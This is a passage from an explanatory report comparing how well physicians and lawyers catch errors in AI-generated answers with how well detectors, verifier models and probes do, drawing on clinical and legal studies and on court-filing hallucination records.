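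### Physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional references. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

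Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), or about half a standard deviation. The participating physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

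Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where about 62% of diagnoses would have been right. That figure doesn't measure how often physicians spotted the wrong recommendations, because a physician who never opened the recommendation could still get the case right, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

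The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. Physicians in the faulty-advice group received three wrong recommendations and lacked three right ones that the other group had. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how hard the cases were without help, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists also did much worse when they received wrong suggestions about mammograms.

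### Replies to patients

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, which amounts to a hit rate of about 33%. Only one of the 20 corrected all four.

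Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to recognise an emergency. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other, a child, had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft discussed stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians addressed that omission. For each of the other errors, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix it adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

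Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without editing it. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician has checked the medical content.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might do even worse in a clinic where fewer than four drafts in 18 are faulty.

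Physicians may also behave differently with real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several pilots in working clinics. In three of these pilots, clinicians initially used only 12% to 20% of the drafts they received. In one of the three, they used 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed edits. Clinicians seem to send drafts untouched much less often in practice than in the simulation, though these findings don't show whether they caught the errors.

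Undetected errors can be serious. In a simulated study that Hu, Guo and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### Confidence signals on licensing questions

Bentegeac and colleagues ran nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.71 for the weakest model to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The AUROC of expressed confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, so for some models it was close to guessing. These figures differ by up to 0.02 from those in the paper's detailed results. Expressed confidence was nearly always above 80 out of 100, whether the answer was right or wrong, and for GPT-3.5 it was typically 100.

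The table gives hit rates and false-alarm rates for five of the models, each at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Token probability: hits | Token probability: false alarms | Expressed confidence: hits | Expressed confidence: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 21% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 29% | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 34% | 28% | 10% |
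| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 88% | 56% | 48% | 45% |

GPT-4o's hit rate of 87% is hard to compare with the physicians' 33% in the patient-message simulation because the tasks have little in common. Each exam question had one right letter, and the detector only had to judge the letter that the model chose. A reply to a patient contains dozens of statements, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. The physicians were also trying to get through their messages, while a detector only scores answers.

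Raw token probabilities would probably mislead a physician. The best threshold for GPT-4o rounded to 100%, so the detector would flag an answer even if the model gave it a probability of 99%. Of the answers above the threshold, 98% were right, compared with 66% of those below it. A useful display would have to show something like those two percentages, and someone would first have to measure them for that model and type of question.

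Token probability also did worse in some other settings. Its AUROC on licensing questions from mainland China was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Bentegeac and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy because they thought asking a model the same question dozens of times was impractical in a clinic.

### Doctors and models reading the same notes

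Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) compared doctors with language models directly in *MEDEC*. They collected 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one inserted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Most are based on medical exam questions, and their errors are wrong answers written into the case description. Another 488 are real notes from three hospital systems, and medical students inserted errors into half of them.

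Two doctors judged 569 of the 925 test notes, and the models judged all 925. The doctors correctly judged whether a note contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 70.2% of the time. The difference between Claude and the second doctor is too small to mean much with this number of notes. The doctors scored 65.9% and 66.8% at identifying the faulty sentence, barely above Claude's 65.6%.

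Accuracy doesn't show how often a reader misses errors or raises false alarms. But Ben Abacha and colleagues also report hit rates for each type of error, and combining these with the accuracies gives both rates. The doctors' figures in the table are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the notes the doctors checked had the same mix of errors as the full test set.

| Reader | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
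|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | about 81% | about 22% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | about 71% | about 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% |

Claude raised false alarms about as often as Doctor 1 but found far fewer errors. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, found nearly all of the errors but also flagged most of the correct notes. Both doctors were more accurate than the models, and Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperform them. But o1-preview's low accuracy may be due more to how readily it flagged notes than to how well it could tell correct notes from incorrect ones. Under the usual bell-curve model, o1-preview would catch about 78% of errors at Doctor 2's false-alarm rate, more than Doctor 2 did, and about 72% at Doctor 1's rate, fewer than Doctor 1 did. Its skill may therefore have been between that of the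 two doctors. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from the one pair of detection and false-alarm rates observed for o1-preview.

Accuracy also varied with the source of the notes. On the notes based on exam questions, o1-preview had an accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for Doctor 2. On the real hospital notes, o1-preview fell to 58%, while the doctors scored 76% and 77%. Ben Abacha and colleagues suspect that o1-preview was trained on the exam material, which is public, unlike the hospital notes. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude improved from 68% on the exam-based notes to 75% on the hospital notes. The hospital notes are closer to what doctors read at work, and on those notes both doctors were at least as accurate as either model.

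### A faulty note and its correct twin

A reader who flags most notes will find most errors without much skill. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) therefore uses pairs of notes that describe the same case and differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. A model reads each note separately and succeeds on a pair only if it flags the faulty note and passes the correct one, so guessing with even odds on each note would succeed on 25% of pairs.

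Of the 15 open models they tested, 13 averaged less than 25% across four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The best, Qwen 3-32B, averaged 28%. This doesn't mean that the models were worse than guessing at telling the notes apart. If a model's verdicts on the two notes were independent, we would expect

share of pairs right = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

so a model that flags almost everything gets very few pairs right. For example, Gemma 3-27B flagged 85% of the faulty notes and 79% of the correct ones. It had a slight ability to tell them apart, but the formula predicts success on only 18% of pairs. The actual figure was 10%. Every model did worse than the formula predicts on every set of notes, probably because the twins share nearly all of their text. If something harmless in one note looks suspicious to a model, it will usually look suspicious in the other note too.

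F1, the usual score in this field, also rewards flagging too many notes. A model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the notes are faulty. On the exam-based MEDEC notes, the three open models with the highest F1 got only 4.5% to 5.9% of the pairs right. A hospital that chose its detector by F1 could easily end up with the least informative one.

Zhang and Beheshti also ran one closed model, GPT-5 mini, on the exam-based MEDEC notes. It got 42.3% of the pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. The average of its hit rate and its success rate on correct notes was 69%, which matches Doctor 2's accuracy on the same collection but is below Doctor 1's 81%. GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

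Ben Abacha and colleagues didn't score their doctors on pairs. Applying the formula to the doctors' overall rates gives estimates of about 63% and 51%, but the true figures could be lower for the same reason that the models' were.

The models were much better at finding the sentence in question than at judging whether it was wrong. When Zhang and Beheshti asked each model to quote its evidence, the quotes from faulty MEDEC notes overlapped with the wrong sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. But when a model flagged both notes of a pair, it had often quoted the wrong sentence in one and its corrected version in the other. So a weak model might still be useful for showing physicians which sentence to check. Zhang and Beheshti suggest using such models to screen notes for human review, provided errors are common enough to keep false alarms manageable.

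Medical training helped too. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3-27B, got 23% of pairs right, compared with 10% for Gemma 3-27B. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for medically trained models across 30 medical benchmarks, including MEDEC.

Small changes in the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. On one English set, Llama 3.1-70B got between 9% and 45% of the pairs right, depending on the wording of the prompt and whether its choice of words involved randomness. A physician's threshold can also shift, but these results make it hard to treat a model's performance as fixed.

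### A jury of models and a panel of physicians

Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, tested whether language models can check summaries of hospital stays. For each of 30 patients at Stanford, a senior physician picked three facts that a good discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Two AI systems then wrote a summary for every patient. Seven physicians judged whether each fact was present, and their majority view served as the correct answer. A "jury" of ten language models voted on the same question.

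Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who agree on 90% of items when chance alone would produce 50% agreement have a kappa of 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. On summaries by the system based on GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 81%. A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 67%.

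The evidence for the jury's lead is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 29 points, which just includes zero. On the other system's summaries, the jury led by only 2 points, with an interval from −11 to 15. The lower end is slightly beyond the 10-point deficit that Grolleau and colleagues had set as the limit for calling the jury no worse than a physician.

The comparison also sets the vote of ten models against the judgment of one physician. Voting cancels out individual errors, for people and models alike, and each of the ten models alone agreed with the physicians substantially less than the jury did. A fairer test of skill would compare one model with one physician, or a jury with a second panel of physicians. In practice, though, hospitals can afford to run ten models on every summary but not to have seven physicians review each one. A smaller jury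 of three models also met the standard.

The task was narrow because a physician had already specified what to look for, so the models didn't have to detect omissions unaided. The check is still useful, since omissions were the most common fault. According to the jury, GPT-4o included only 48% of the key facts when it wrote a summary in one step, and 65% when it went through the patient's notes one at a time. Depending on the system, summaries contradicted 10% to 25% of the facts. In one case, the jury flagged a summary that described a switch from one blood thinner to another as if the patient had simply started the second drug, an error that a reader who didn't know the case could easily have missed.

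### A verifier with the guidelines

A verifier with good evidence should do better than a model relying on memory. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested such a verifier on 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered each question without access to the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answer into claims and compared each one with passages from four European guidelines. The researchers repeated the test three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

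The verifier rejected 606 claims, counting repeats. Masimov and colleagues checked all of them by hand, and a practising internist reviewed every rejection that seemed justified.

| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim that the verifier misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

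The verifier's precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on the search method. Someone who relied on its judgments would count about twice as many errors as there were.

The verifier did much better than chance, even though its precision was near 50%. To estimate how many errors it had missed, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample overrepresented doubtful claims. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274.

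Adding the 284 errors the verifier caught to the estimated number it missed gives a base rate of about 5%. The verifier's hit rate was then roughly 39% and its false-alarm rate about 2%. Precision was low mainly because errors were rare, as in the earlier example of a detector on 1,000 exam questions. The hit rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, because the verifier could plausibly have missed between 95 and 963 errors.

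A single run of the verifier caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the internist had confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per answer. Repetition also adds false alarms, but agreement among search methods helps identify the real errors. When all four search methods led the verifier to reject the same claim, it was a real error 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

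Masimov and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 to judge the same claims against the same passages. They treat this as an independent check, although GPT-5.4 had also written the answers. It agreed with 82% of the first verifier's justified rejections, but also with 48% of its rejections of correct claims. GPT-5.4 therefore repeated many of the first verifier's mistakes. Disagreement between the two was more informative. The internist found errors in three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, compared with two of the 89 that it didn't dispute. A physician with limited time would do well to check the disputed claims first.

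GPT-5.4 rewrote every claim that the verifier rejected, so a false alarm sometimes led it to replace a correct claim with a wrong one. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure covers only claims that the verifier was still rejecting at the end. The internist's review implies that the verifier also accepted roughly one wrong claim for every four answers.

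This study measured a verifier against an internist's verdicts, which it treated as correct. It didn't measure the internist's own accuracy, so it can't show which of the two spots wrong answers better.

### Which errors each side finds

Doctors do well when an error conflicts with the rest of the case. In MEDEC's hospital notes, every inserted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and both doctors judged about three quarters of those notes correctly. They also found about 80% of wrong drug choices across the whole test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found fewer of these errors, and o1-preview raised far more false alarms. There is too little evidence on newer models to say whether they now match the doctors.

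A verifier is probably better than a physician at catching errors in the exact details of a guideline. In the cardiology study, two thirds of the confirmed errors were shifted numbers or changes in how strongly a guideline recommends something. One answer gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute for a fast heart rhythm, where the guideline gives 170. Few physicians would notice this without looking it up, since nothing else in the answer would seem odd. The verifier also missed it, even though it could search the guideline, but it can check every number in every answer, which no physician has time to do.

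Physicians and detectors both have difficulty spotting omissions. If a draft fails to tell a patient to go to hospital, there are no words for a token-probability detector to score and no claim for a claim-by-claim verifier to check. A probe might learn to recognise incomplete answers, but only if the people who labelled its training data marked them as wrong. MEDEC and the paired test, which test language models as error-finders, don't measure whether the models catch omissions, because both use errors that replace one statement with another.

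Physicians can notice an omission, but *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that this is particularly hard because they have to recognise what is absent. The 15 physicians who failed to deal with the missed ketoacidosis presumably knew the condition well, but nothing in the text they were editing reminded them of it. The jury of models could find omissions because physicians had listed the important facts beforehand, which seems a sensible way to divide the work. But such a list wouldn't have helped the child with ketoacidosis unless somebody had already thought of that diagnosis.

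Physicians should have the clearest advantage in checking facts about a particular patient. The cardiology verifier automatically marked every claim about an individual patient as unverifiable, since a general guideline can't settle whether this patient has kidney disease. A detector with access to the medical record can check such claims. Grolleau and colleagues describe a system called VeriFact that does this, but they point out that records can be outdated and that the system doesn't distinguish the most important facts from the rest.

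Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers also tested draft replies by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. The drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026). A physician who has treated someone for ten years may see at once that a draft ignores an earlier operation.

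No one yet knows how often physicians catch such errors in practice. Qazi and colleagues used fictional cases, Biro and colleagues used simulated messages, and the doctors in MEDEC read notes about patients they didn't know. None of these experiments tested physicians on their own patients, so the results may underestimate how many errors physicians can find.

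## Do lawyers spot wrong legal answers better than detectors do?

Little is known about how often lawyers catch wrong answers from language models. Courts have recorded hundreds of filings in which lawyers cited invented cases, but nobody records the invented cases that lawyers removed before filing. Researchers have tested detectors more thoroughly, but mostly on errors that a model wrote on request. They didn't ask lawyers to judge the same answers, so any comparison is indirect. Whether lawyers or detectors do better probably depends on the error. Software with a legal database can establish whether a case exists, which a lawyer can't do from memory, but deciding whether the case governs a client's situation often takes legal judgement.

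### Three ways a citation can be wrong

Lawyers support a legal claim by citing an authority, such as a statute or an earlier court decision. A model can invent the authority. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. Finding an invented case takes little legal skill, because a lawyer only has to look up the citation in a legal database and check that the name, court and date match.

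A legal filing can cite a real case that doesn't support its claim. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. A text search would have exposed the false quotations, but to find the inaccurate account, someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the argument, without mistaking a dissenting judge's view for the court's.

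Finally, a citation can be accurate but not apply. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could correctly cite the federal rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but another part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the person hurry, but the opposite mistake could make someone miss their chance to appeal.

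The law also changes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that Lexis+ AI, a research tool sold to lawyers, applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Most American lawyers would notice that error without looking anything up, but few would notice an outdated filing deadline in another state. A lawyer has to check which court's law governs, who the parties are, what stage the case has reached and whether the rule has since changed to rule out such errors.

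### How often legal answers are wrong

According to Magesh and colleagues, a 2024 study by Dahl and others found that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Magesh and colleagues then tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 queries. These tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Hallucinations included any false statement and any false claim that a source supported a statement, so these rates cover much more than invented cases. *Fact or Fiction?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports that Westlaw's tool had improved since earlier tests but still hallucinated regularly.

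The evidence as of 2026 is mixed. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed answers from eight research systems to 317 questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The systems used GPT-4, GPT-5 and two small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026 or about commercial tools.

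Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, so reviewing them takes a lot of work. On data protection law, one GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer. On average, only 1.5% of an answer's claims were unsupported, but 20% of the answers contained at least one. A lawyer reviewing five answers would have to check about 90 claims and would typically find one faulty answer.

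These rates are rough. For the same system on the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 8% of answers had an unsupported claim but 17% had a claim that the evidence contradicted. Their definitions count every contradicted claim as unsupported, so the second rate cannot be higher than the first. The two rates probably come from comparing the answers with different texts. Das and colleagues also list expert review of the labels as future work.

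Questions with a false premise caused particular trouble. One asked how data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it doesn't. On false-premise questions that a legal expert wrote for a second test, between 6% and 55% of answers contained an unsupported claim. Only three of the original 317 questions depended on jurisdiction or date, so the study hardly tests whether the systems cite law that doesn't apply.

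### The record of court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

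Most of the people caught were not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Courts usually didn't establish which AI tool the lawyer had used, but 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

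Judges miss invented cases too. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented cases, and the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it was based on authorities that did not exist.

The database mostly contains invented authorities and documents, which are the easiest errors to prove. They appeared in 42 of the 50 latest entries on Charlotin's page in early May 2026. Fifteen of the 50 involved a misrepresented case, and 14 of those also involved another kind of error. Judges probably overlook many misrepresented cases, or treat them as ordinary bad argument and never mention AI.

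The database shows that lawyers miss errors, but it can't show how often. The calculation would be

miss rate = wrong citations that lawyers missed / all wrong citations that lawyers received

Lawyers' miss rate is the share of errors they fail to catch before filing. The database can't be used to calculate it, because it leaves out the errors lawyers caught and includes those they missed only if somebody else noticed them and a judge wrote about them. Suppose each of the 587 American entries stands for one missed error and there were no others. If lawyers caught another 587, their miss rate would be 50%, but if they caught 58,000, it would be about 1%.

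The entries also don't show that lawyers looked at a fake case and failed to recognise it. In *Mata*, the court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance". A lawyer who never looks up a citation has poor checking habits, but that doesn't show how well lawyers spot errors when they try. Some lawyers don't check properly even after a direct warning. In June 2026 Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, reported that lawyers caught citing fake cases had filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

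New cases seem to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 cases, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, total 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added some 230 older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters may also grow. The count would also fall if models now misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, but filings would not then be more reliable to the same degree.

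### Tests of lawyers

A proper test would give lawyers a set of AI answers, some of them wrong, and measure how often they catch the wrong answers and how often they flag correct ones by mistake. Few if any such experiments exist. Researchers have run several randomised trials of legal work with AI, but these used law students and mainly measured speed and quality.

In a trial of AI-assisted legal work, a student might lose marks for leaving an invented case in a memo, but the mark wouldn't show how many errors the student had found and removed. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested how AI summaries and highlighting affected the efficiency of 206 students. *AI-Powered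 Lawyering* describes a trial of newer tools on six legal tasks. Midwest Frontier AI reports that a trial of about 100 students in April 2026 compared using AI from the start with using it only as a final editor. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later, even without it.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) is the closest thing to evidence on error-spotting. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty graded 189 essay answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the same answers.

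The graduate found that 676 of the 3,016 mentions were false, including 15% of the statutes and 67% of the precedents. The experts had commented on 104 of the answers but pointed out invented sources in only seven comments. All seven were about o3, whose 63 answers contained 539 false mentions, more than eight per answer.

The experts may have noticed more problems than they reported. Comments were optional, nobody had asked them to check citations, and some of their other comments mentioned missing or incorrect statutes. They may also have seen little point in listing every fault in answers that scored an average of 26 out of 100. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that experts who read for the quality of the reasoning leave most false citations unreported. The person who found them needed access to the sources more than a professor's knowledge of the law.

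Checking whether a real source supports a claim is slower. A law teacher writing in the Law Society Journal found this particularly hard when reviewing students' assignments.

### Language models as citation checkers

Language models can do some of that reading. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses explaining what the court held. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test called PARCEL from 3,396 such notes about decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the notes are right, half contradict the decision, and a quarter contain something the decision doesn't mention. Seven models judged each note against the full decision.

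The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and all but one of the models reached at least 90%. Together, the seven models caught about 96% of the notes that contradicted the decision and 85% of the notes that lacked support. They wrongly flagged about 2% of the correct notes. Contradictions are easier to find because the decision contains a passage that conflicts with the note, whereas a model has to check the whole decision to establish that support is missing.

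The table shows the share of wrong notes that the models classified correctly.

| How the note is wrong | Average of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a condition, such as "if" to "regardless of" | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Reverses the outcome | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Swaps in another name or statute from the decision | 91% | 98% | 81% |
| Confuses the majority with a dissent | 86% | 86% | 93% |
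| Adds a plausible detail | 81% | 96% | 45% |
| Mentions an argument that never came up | 80% | 93% | 72% |
| Adds a precedent that the decision never mentions | 72% | 95% | 24% |

Added precedents caused the largest drop, but much of it came from Llama, the weakest model. The other six models averaged about 83%. Gemini did worst at telling the majority's view from a dissent, which a trained lawyer would rarely get wrong after reading the decision.

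Demir and Canbaz call an added precedent a "phantom citation", but it may be a real case that the decision doesn't discuss. The models only had to check whether the precedent appeared in the text they were given, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell whether a case exists.

The models probably do somewhat better on PARCEL than they would on real filings. A language model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, was instructed to write the wrong notes. Gemini 3 Flash then came first in the test, and may have had an advantage in judging its own work. Three quarters of the notes are also wrong, far more than in a normal brief. If one note in 20 were wrong and the seven models kept their combined hit rate of 92% and false-alarm rate of 2.2%, their precision would be about 69%. About one flag in three would then be a false alarm, which a lawyer could easily tolerate.

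Some of the models' mistakes are debatable. One note described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gave only the statute's number, so PARCEL labels the description unsupported, and most models failed by accepting it. But Demir and Canbaz acknowledge that the description is legally accurate, and a New York lawyer who knew the statute might well accept it too.

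No lawyers took the test. A careful lawyer with the full decision might match the best model, but would take far longer than the model to check every citation in a brief. *Fact or Fiction?* offers some evidence on more natural errors. It found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could reliably check legal answers, including real output from Westlaw's tool, against their cited sources.

### A probe that may have learned the verdict

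Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tested probes, which use only a model's activations, unlike a verifier model that reads the cited decision. Three small open models predicted whether India's Supreme Court would accept an appeal, in what the study describes as bail cases, and whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. An answer counted as right if it matched the court's decision. The probes had an AUROC above 0.85 in 38 of 48 combinations of model, court and type of activation.

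Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 54.84% of the Indian cases, barely better than a coin toss. When Santra and colleagues reversed every answer that the probe flagged, accuracy rose to 74.85%. When they withheld those answers instead, accuracy on the rest was 84.52%, but the system answered only 43% of the cases.

These gains are too large for the probe to be detecting only the model's uncertainty. Reversing the flagged answers helps only if more than half of them are wrong, and a model guessing between two possible answers should be wrong only about half the time.

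The probe flagged 85% of Llama's wrong answers and 34% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, Llama would give about 452 wrong answers and 548 right ones. Reversing every flagged answer would correct about 385 and spoil about 187, raising accuracy by about 20 percentage points. About 67% of the flagged answers were wrong, so the probe must have used information about the likely verdict that Llama's answers didn't reflect.

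The probe could have learned this information from its training labels. If an appeal can only succeed or fail, anyone who knows Llama's answer and whether it was right also knows what the court decided. A probe can therefore do well by detecting Llama's answer in the activations and predicting the verdict itself. The probe trained on about 3,000 Indian cases with known outcomes. The European case texts also include judicial reasoning, which might reveal the result.

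Another possibility is that Llama's activations already contained the right verdict but Llama didn't use it. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could train a second classifier on the same activations to predict the verdict directly, without labels for whether Llama was right. If it also reached about 75%, the probe would probably just be predicting case outcomes. Testing the probe on cases from a different court would also help, since a general signal of doubt should carry over better than patterns in Indian appeals. Santra and colleagues report neither test and don't compare the probes with token probability.

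The European court found a violation in 66% of the test cases, so always answering "violation" would beat all three models on their own, which scored between 54% and 61%. This baseline also makes the 75% reached by the best system with reversed answers less impressive. The AUROCs may be optimistic because they come from held-out cases in the same collection as the training data. On the separate Indian test cases, the Llama probe's flag rates suggest an AUROC of about 0.85 under the usual bell-curve model, below the reported 0.95.

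Even a perfect predictor of verdicts wouldn't find the errors that worry lawyers most, such as citations of invented cases. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a legally sound argument can still lose, so predicting defeat is useful to a client but doesn't show whether the argument contains such errors. The token-based score that Pawar and colleagues tested on finance and law questions is more relevant, but nobody has compared it with lawyers on the same answers.

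### What a database lookup can settle

Looking up a case or statute can show whether it exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Software can do this for every citation in a filing, and Charlotin has built a reference checker to do so. The check has to find the decision itself, because a search for an invented case may now return a real court's criticism of someone who cited it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent such authorities. It also quotes a new court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

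A lookup can also settle some questions of date and jurisdiction. Legal databases record which court decided a case, when a statute changed and whether a later decision overruled an earlier one. Checking these records would have caught Lexis+ AI's use of the overruled abortion standard. But a later decision often limits an earlier one without overruling it, and a lawyer then has to judge whether the relevant part still stands.

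Whether a rule applies also depends on the client's facts. In the veterans' case, the database contains both the 30-day and the 60-day deadline, and which one applies depends on who the other party is. A verifier that receives only the answer and its cited source would find the 30-day deadline in the source and accept the answer. It could catch the mistake if it also received the question. But if the client never mentioned that the opponent was a federal agency, a lawyer would have to think to ask.

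Checking whether a case supports a claim is partly lookup and partly judgement. PARCEL suggests that good models can find most plain contradictions and unsupported details when they are given the text of the decision. Legal judgement matters more when lawyers could reasonably disagree about how far a decision extends, since no text in the database gives the answer. It also matters more when a brief leaves out the most important case against its argument, because there is no citation to look up.

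## Do programmers spot wrong code better than detectors do?

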